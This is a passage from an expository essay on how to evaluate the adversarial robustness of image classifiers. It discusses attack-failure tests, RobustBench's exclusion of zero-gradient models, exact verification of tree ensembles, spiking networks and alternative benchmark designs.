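An evaluator can also test an attack on a model that is known to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turn the defended model itself into such a target by replacing its last layer. For each test image they do the following:

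1. Sample random points well inside the allowed region around the image, and others exactly on its boundary.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points, including the original image, in class 0 and the boundary points in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the original image.
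5. Try about as many random points as the attack had queries, to check that the task is not trivial.

Every boundary point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so a sound attack should nearly always find one. The rest of the network stays the same, so anything in those layers that hampers the attack on the real model should also hamper it on the new classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time and well above the rate of random search. The attack may use gradients, queries or only labels.

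The test rejected the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defenses. Stronger attacks have broken all 11, including a training method by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The attack in that method's original evaluation found a planted example for only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some layers kept updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model from step to step. They froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

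The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed in only 60% of cases, which would have been a clear warning before anyone built a better attack.

The two evaluations that wrongly passed had different problems. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the ensemble of low-precision networks, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could make the model classify it correctly. The test could not reveal this because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

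Evaluators can make the task harder by placing the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples, but if they go too far, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random search. They treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, because an attack that finds planted examples may still miss the natural ones, which can lie in directions harder to find.

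### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for faults in the attack as it runs. They propose six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average among 100 points very close to the image | EOT |
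| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

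The first indicator is close to an automatic version of RobustBench's condition on gradients. The other five cover failures that can occur when the gradient is not zero. The k-winners-take-all network, for example, did not trigger the first indicator but triggered the second on all ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues averaged over nearby points, corrected the attack code and ran more steps, which reduced the network's accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators remained active, so they expected that a longer attack could lower the accuracy further.

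Some evaluations needed only simple repairs. An ensemble defense by Pang and colleagues kept 48% accuracy when its designers ran PGD for only ten steps, but 100 steps reduced this to 0%. The original attack on a JPEG defense ignored the compression, and using BPDA with a better objective reduced accuracy from 74% to 1%. None of the indicators fired for an undefended network or an ordinary adversarially trained one, both of which had sound evaluations. The silent-success error was also common outside these defenses. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries.

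Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. An attack with imbalanced gradients could trigger none of the six indicators, because it has a stable gradient, converges, and succeeds when the perturbation size is unlimited. The remedies for the last two indicators also require designing a new loss or a better stand-in model, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate.

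### AutoAttack's own warnings

AutoAttack includes a few checks of this kind. According to its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, they date from September 2021 and cover cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. Some flag models that violate one of the three restrictions, for example because they are random or have zero gradients.

RobustBench uses another check to mark entries that satisfy the restrictions but may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues added it after Square Attack exposed the k-winners-take-all network. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in a test set of 10,000. In 2021, the k-winners-take-all network was the only entry with this mark.

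RobustBench would admit both single models with a front end but flag their scores, since they would easily trigger the warning. Square Attack lowered accuracy by 51.4 points for the model trained at ε = 2/255 and by 21.8 points for the one trained at 8/255. Until someone ran a better attack, the second model would still appear on the leaderboard with 60.8%, well above the 44.04% that AutoAttack gives for Madry and colleagues' network.

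For the ensemble that scored 90.8%, Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. That drop exceeds the threshold, but the score was still at least 72 points too high, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the size of the error. An ordinary user might not see even this drop, because when AutoAttack detects randomness, it recommends its version for random models, which contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues had added Square Attack themselves. They also call the message about randomness "easy-to-miss" and report that they at first applied AutoAttack to random models without knowing that it could fail.

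Pintor and colleagues criticize the Square Attack warning because a black-box attack takes a lot of computation and may fail to find adversarial examples. Their results also show why each gradient-based attack needs to be checked separately. On a model that rejects suspicious inputs, APGD reduced accuracy to 2% with the cross-entropy loss, but only to 20% with the DLR loss. The model gave nearly equal scores to all classes for unusual images, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. On another such model, the two losses reduced accuracy to 3% and 68%. AutoAttack's warning compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks as a group, so it misses cases where one of them fails but another succeeds.

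## What the exclusion leaves out, and the alternatives to it

The rule against zero gradients excludes many models whose scores would be unreliable. It also excludes some models whose robustness can be computed exactly, and others whose designers made them discrete to save energy.

### Decision trees and exact verification

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 3 is above 0.5. Its output stays constant until one of the answers changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Most tree models used in practice are ensembles, which add up the scores of tens or hundreds of trees. PGD doesn't work on single trees or ensembles, but their structure makes it possible to prove how robust they are.

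*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) begins with a single tree. Each leaf, or end point, has a box, the range of feature values that leads to it. The smallest change that alters the label is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label. Suppose an input has the values 0.45 and 0.70, and the only leaf with a different label requires the first value to be above 0.5 and the second to be at most 0.6. An attacker must raise the first value by just over 0.05 and lower the second by 0.10. Under the ℓ∞ limit only the larger change counts, so the input is safe for every ε below 0.10.

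In an ensemble, the attacker needs a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach. The verifier looks for such combinations in four steps:

1. Discard every leaf whose box lies outside the attacker's limit.
2. Link two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap.
3. Find every set that has one leaf from each tree and in which all pairs are linked.
4. Add up the scores in each set. If no total changes the label, the input has no adversarial example within the limit.

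The third step relies on the fact that if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares at least one point. This isn't true of all shapes. Three circles, for example, can overlap in pairs without having a point in common. The region allowed by the ℓ∞ limit is also a box, so the leaves in each set share a point that the attacker is allowed to use.

The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so for large ensembles Chen and colleagues compute a bound. They add up the scores of the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree, whether or not the leaves' boxes overlap. If this total leaves the label unchanged, they have proved the input safe. If not, they merge the trees into small groups, keep only the combinations that are possible within each group, and repeat the calculation. The bound gets tighter with each round of merging and is exact once all the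 trees are in one group.

For an MNIST ensemble of 200 trees trained for robustness, this method proved that 78% of the test images were safe at ε = 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, while an exact solver took about ten minutes.

Exact results also show how inaccurate a gradient-free attack can be on models with zero gradients. The table gives the average size of the smallest harmful change, with all features scaled between 0 and 1 and an attack that uses only the predicted label.

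| Dataset and training | Proved lower bound | Exact value | Attack's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, normal | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| MNIST 2 versus 6, normal | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| MNIST 2 versus 6, robust | 0.308 | 0.313 | 0.397 |
| Web spam, normal | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |
| Web spam, robust | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

The attack's estimate of robustness was only 5% too high on the breast cancer data but about 36 times too high on the normally trained web spam model. The estimate was still higher for the robustly trained web spam model than for the normal one, but by less than twofold, when the true difference was about twentyfold. These results support the premise that gradient-free attacks are a poor substitute for gradient-based ones. They also show that an evaluator may not need an attack at all. On the normally trained web spam model, the proof took 0.4 seconds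 per input and the attack took 5.8.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, verify ensembles of stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. Each stump depends on one feature, so the verifier can find the worst allowed value of each feature separately and add up the results. This gives the exact worst case for the ensemble, and the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of stumps. For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst case of each tree, which gives a lower bound on robustness, and train the trees to improve that bound.

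Their boosted trees had a robust accuracy of 87.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, about the same as the 88.50% that AutoAttack gives for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the same limit. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, however, the trees' robust accuracy was only 25.3%, far below the leaderboard's best. The trees are not a counterexample to RobustBench's claim that no defense relying solely on zero gradients is competitive, because RobustBench does not rank models on MNIST and the trees' robustness comes from the training method rather than from the zero gradient.

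### Nearest neighbours and binarized networks

A nearest-neighbour classifier also has a simple robustness guarantee. Suppose the closest training image with the predicted label is at distance a from the input, and the closest with any other label is at distance b. If an attacker moves the input by r, the first distance grows to at most a + r and the second shrinks to at least b − r, so the label can't change while r is less than (b − a)/2. With a = 8.0 and b = 9.2, for example, no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.6 can alter the label, which covers the benchmark's ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The guarantee doesn't make the classifier accurate, and for many images the two distances may be so close that it covers only very small changes.

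Binarized networks restrict weights and activations to two values. Each unit's output depends only on whether a weighted count of its inputs passes a threshold, so a verifier can translate the network into logical conditions and use a solver to check whether any allowed input changes the label. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) cites work on efficient exact verification of such networks. During training, designers usually replace the zero derivative with a smooth substitute, so a binarized network can return a non-zero gradient in software even though its exact gradient is zero.

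Croce and colleagues justify their restrictions by pointing to non-certified defenses, but the restrictions as written apply to every classifier. They leave out certified results separately, because lower bounds are often far too low. That is a good reason not to rank certified lower bounds alongside the upper bounds that attacks give. If one model has a proved robust accuracy of at least 50% and another has resisted attacks on 55% of images, either could be more robust. But loose bounds don't justify leaving out a model that researchers have verified exactly, because its score is both a lower and an upper bound and would be more reliable than any other on the leaderboard.

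### A tilt toward adversarial training

Croce and colleagues concede that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but don't say toward what. They also observe that the best entries are all variants of PGD adversarial training, with additions such as extra data and averaged weights. All the models in their public collection at the time were versions of ResNet or WideResNet, two closely related network designs. The benchmark doesn't require these designs, but its rule favours adversarial training, which needs a gradient to produce its training examples efficiently.

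The leaderboard's stated purpose is to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. If it admits mainly one family of ideas, its results can't show that this family is better than the excluded ones. The rule also gives researchers a reason to avoid discrete designs, which aren't eligible for the leaderboard.

Adversarial training would probably lead the leaderboard even without the exclusion rule. Athalye and colleagues did not exclude models for their gradients when they surveyed ICLR 2018 defenses, and the only two defenses that held up used adversarial training. There is also little sign that adversarially trained networks do well only because the benchmark uses the same kind of attack as their training. If that were so, gradient-free attacks should find many adversarial examples that PGD misses, but on these networks they usually find fewer than PGD does. The rule's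 bias toward adversarial training is therefore mainly a risk that the leaderboard will miss a future defense that is robust but excluded.

### Spiking neural networks

Spiking neural networks use discrete signals mainly to save energy. A spiking unit adds its inputs over several time steps to a quantity called the membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit sends a 1, called a spike, and resets; otherwise it sends a 0. Because the signals are only zeros and ones, suitable chips can replace multiplication with addition. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, cite figures for an older chip technology, on which an addition uses 0.9 picojoules and a multiplication followed by an addition uses 4.6.

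The spike is a step function of the potential, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Designers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, which, as in BPDA, replaces the step with a smooth curve on the backward pass. One common curve has the derivative

1 / (1 + (πv)²)

where v is the potential minus the threshold. It equals 1 at the threshold and falls to 0.09 when v = 1. An automatic check would find a non-zero gradient, although the exact gradient of the model is zero almost everywhere. RobustBench's rule doesn't specify which of the two counts.

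*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) reports that some spiking networks are robust without any defense. Its best CIFAR-10 network had 73.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.55% under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 22.71% for a spiking network with regularized adversarial training. Luu and Luu attribute this robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. One source of the zeros is max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region and sends the gradient back only to that value. When they replaced it with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, accuracy under PGD fell to 33.29%.

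The pooling experiment doesn't show that sparse gradients make a network robust. Average pooling may have given PGD a more useful gradient without making the network any easier to fool. The network also encodes each pixel as a series of spikes whose weights halve at each time step, like the digits of a binary number. This rounds the input, so an attacker needs a good surrogate for the encoding as well as for the spikes. The reported tests used only one-step and seven-step gradient attacks. Luu and Luu suggest that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results, and they call for stronger attacks on models with very sparse gradients.

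In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested networks against longer attacks. Their method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), trains units to keep their potentials away from the threshold and adds random noise to the potentials. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 after different numbers of PGD steps.

| Training | Unaltered images | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
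|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Normal, with TGO | 88.79% | 11.67% | 6.14% | 1.52% | 0.45% |
| Regularized adversarial | 91.44% | 23.90% | 19.81% | 16.24% | 14.18% |
| Regularized adversarial, with TGO | 87.33% | 54.59% | 47.69% | 38.07% | 33.13% |

The normally trained network's accuracy fell to zero after seven attack steps, so spikes alone don't make a classifier robust. TGO seems to help when combined with adversarial training, since its advantage was still 19 points at 40 steps. But accuracy was still falling then, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

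TGO also weakens the attack, because surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold and moving potentials away from it makes the gradient smaller and sparser. The same shift may also make the network more stable, since a unit far from its threshold needs a larger disturbance to change its output. To separate these effects, an evaluator would need a surrogate that remains informative far from the threshold.

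On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues used a stronger attack, APGD, and averaged over the noise with EOT. After seven steps, TGO with adversarial training had 18.93% accuracy, and an earlier method that also makes gradients sparse had 14.48%. After 40 steps, the figures were 7.53% and 7.20%. Most of TGO's apparent advantage disappeared when the attack ran longer, even though EOT averaged only three random draws.

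### The choice of surrogate in attacks on spiking networks

An attacker doesn't have to use the surrogate gradient from training. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) warns that a poor gradient estimate can make a spiking network look robust, so it runs white-box attacks with several surrogates. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) found that changing the surrogate's shape or settings can make an attack stronger. It concludes that attacks with the training surrogate could wrongly suggest that spiking networks are more robust than ordinary ones, a claim some earlier papers had made.

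*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes a better test. The test attacks each image with one surrogate after another until an attack succeeds, using PGD and both APGD losses, and it also runs the gradient-free Square Attack. A benchmark could standardize this procedure more easily than BPDA for arbitrary preprocessing, because most spiking networks use the same step function and there are few reasonable surrogates. Researchers don't yet use it consistently. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (October 2026) still lists one-step gradient attacks, PGD and their variants as the most common attacks in the field.

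Spiking networks for other tasks can also be very fragile. Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that locates objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced its average precision from 0.528 to 0.042. The network still produced more than 70% as many detections as before, but nearly all of them were wrong. Average precision isn't comparable with classification accuracy, but the result is another reason to doubt that spikes alone protect a network.

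### A semi-discrete classifier that would lead the table

The model in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* is discrete because it classifies images using prototypes that depend on provisional labels. An ordinary adversarially trained network first assigns a provisional label to each image in a batch. The model then averages the internal features of the images with the same label to get a prototype for each class, and mixes these with stable prototypes from training. Each image's final label is that of the prototype closest to its features. A tiny change to an image can alter its provisional label, and so change the prototypes abruptly.

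Adding this procedure to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 76.4%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7% to 91.9%. The procedure also raised the robust accuracy of the other three CIFAR-10 networks in the study by 1.6 to 5.6 points. A robust accuracy of 76.4% would be the highest on the leaderboard.

To account for the discontinuity, the evaluation tested the new model on adversarial examples computed on the ordinary classifier and on a fully smooth version of the new model. It also used Square Attack. These tests showed that the apparent robustness of an earlier version, which used only the batch prototypes, was an artifact, because adversarial examples for the ordinary classifier fooled it too.

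There are still good reasons to doubt the 2.3-point gain. The examples used against the defended network came from stand-in models, while the original network was attacked directly. The final score is the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each broke 24% of the images and half of those images were broken by both, the first method would give 76% accuracy and the second 64%. MeanSparse's similar gain on the same network disappeared under BPDA.

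Another problem is that the prototypes depend on the other images in the batch, so the model can give the same image different labels in different batches. The benchmark's definition of robust accuracy assumes that an image has a single prediction, and it doesn't specify whether the attacker may also alter the other images. A maintainer would have to settle this before ranking the model, even if its gradient were perfect.

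### Whether a slower attack counts as robustness

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* suggests that obfuscated gradients may make real-world attacks harder, but accepts that a rigorous evaluation has to assume an attacker who can get around them. On this view, a defense that makes an easy attack hard has some value, and a benchmark that ignores the difference discards useful information.

Athalye and colleagues reply that if two defenses are equally robust, and finding an adversarial example takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other, the robustness "has not increased". With the slower attack, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on one machine would take about 28 hours instead of three. An attacker who has the model can wait that long or rent more machines. Designing the attack may take an expert weeks, but others can reuse the code once it is published.

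The resources an attack requires matter more when the attacker has to pay for every attempt or finish by a deadline. Someone who can only send images to an online service may face fees, query limits, or a suspended account. If the service returns only labels, an attack can need over two hundred times as many queries, as Ilyas and colleagues found, and may become impractical. Resources also matter more when each success is worth very little, as with spam, because the sender must get many messages through.

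Masking gradients does little to stop an attacker who can only query a model, because that attacker never sees the gradient anyway. Rounding the model's outputs is different because it also reduces what each query reveals. Masking does slow down attackers who have a copy of the model, but they can work offline with no limit on queries. Even an attacker limited to queries may avoid needing so many by training a substitute network, as Papernot and colleagues did.

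A benchmark could measure the effort an attack takes by setting a limit on it, for example by reporting accuracy after 1,000 queries that return only labels. This threat model would differ from RobustBench's white-box one, so its results would need their own table. Athalye and colleagues allow for threat models in which the defender keeps secrets such as the weights, as long as the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model.

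### What other benchmarks have done

Other benchmarks have tried to compare defenses without RobustBench's restrictions. The criticisms below come mainly from Croce and colleagues, who were presenting a competing benchmark.

In 2020, Dong and colleagues published an evaluation that placed no restrictions on the models. It ran many common attacks on a few defenses, including three for the ℓ∞ limit and two for the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10. According to Croce and colleagues, it left out some of the best defenses and attacks, and in a few cases its results suggested more robustness than the original papers had claimed. That is a serious fault, since an independent test should find at least as many adversarial examples as the defense's designers did. The choice of attacks may have caused this, rather than the decision to accept any model, but weak attacks distort a ranking more when it includes every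 kind of model.

DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, tested many combinations of attacks and defenses. Carlini criticized it for averaging results over attacks instead of reporting the worst case. If a defense keeps 90% accuracy under two attacks and 0% under a third, its average is 60%, but a real attacker would use the third. Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC tested defenses under threat models they were not trained for, and that some of its perturbations were far too large. Better design could correct all three faults without excluding any models, but it would not by itself provide a strong attack for a model with zero gradients.

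Instead of running a standard attack, RobustML let designers list their claims on a public website and let outsiders submit evaluations that confirmed or refuted them. This format suits unusual defenses because outsiders can design an attack for each one. However, Croce and colleagues report that outsiders submitted evaluations too rarely for the site to keep giving a full picture of the field. A claim on such a site may remain unrefuted only because nobody has tried to break it.

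Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, gave people a stronger reason to attack each other's models. The competitions had fixed deadlines, so they recorded only the best defenses at the time.

### Separate tables

A separate table for certified models would solve the problem for tree ensembles and other models with usable proofs. It would rank models by proved lower bounds on their robustness, so gradients would be irrelevant and a model could not rank higher by hampering an attack. Anyone could check a result by running the verifier again. The main disadvantage is that a lower bound also depends on the verifier. For the tree ensembles in the earlier table, the proved value ranged from 66% to 99% of the exact one, so a model might rank low only because its structure is hard to verify. The maintainers could reduce this problem by marking exact results and publishing an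 upper bound next to each of the others.

Most defenses the rule targets have no proof of robustness, but a benchmark could list their scores in a table of provisional results. RobustBench already has some of the tools for this. It has warning flags and a column for the best known result, and it sometimes accepts models it can't test itself and marks their results as "unverified". It also keeps separate tables for the ℓ∞ limit, the ℓ2 limit and common image corruptions such as blur, because the scores measure different things.

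Readers need to know that the scores may be very loose upper bounds, and that some may be much looser than others. Labelling them as upper bounds would not convey this, because every RobustBench score from an attack is an upper bound. Sorting the table by score would reward the designs that hamper attacks most, which is the problem the exclusion is meant to prevent. Sorting by date would be better, with each entry listing the attacks tried on it, including the surrogates and the number of steps. For the spiking network with TGO and adversarial training, the entry would show that accuracy was 33.13% after 40 steps and still falling.

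Such a table would also need people to attack its entries, and volunteers may not be enough, judging by RobustML. AI agents could do some of this work, since even an inconsistent attacker can expose a weak defense. Some designers would still advertise a provisional score as if it were a ranked one, and maintainers could do little beyond making the "provisional" label prominent.

Gradient-free attacks are weak and BPDA is difficult to standardize, so scores for zero-gradient models aren't comparable with the others. This is a reason not to rank them together, but it doesn't mean a benchmark must exclude zero-gradient models entirely. The exact results for tree ensembles show that a benchmark can sometimes publish useful information about these models. Croce and colleagues call their restrictions "necessary at the moment" for an accurate and sustainable leaderboard. For a small team that maintains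 a single ranking, excluding the models may be the only practical way to keep them separate.
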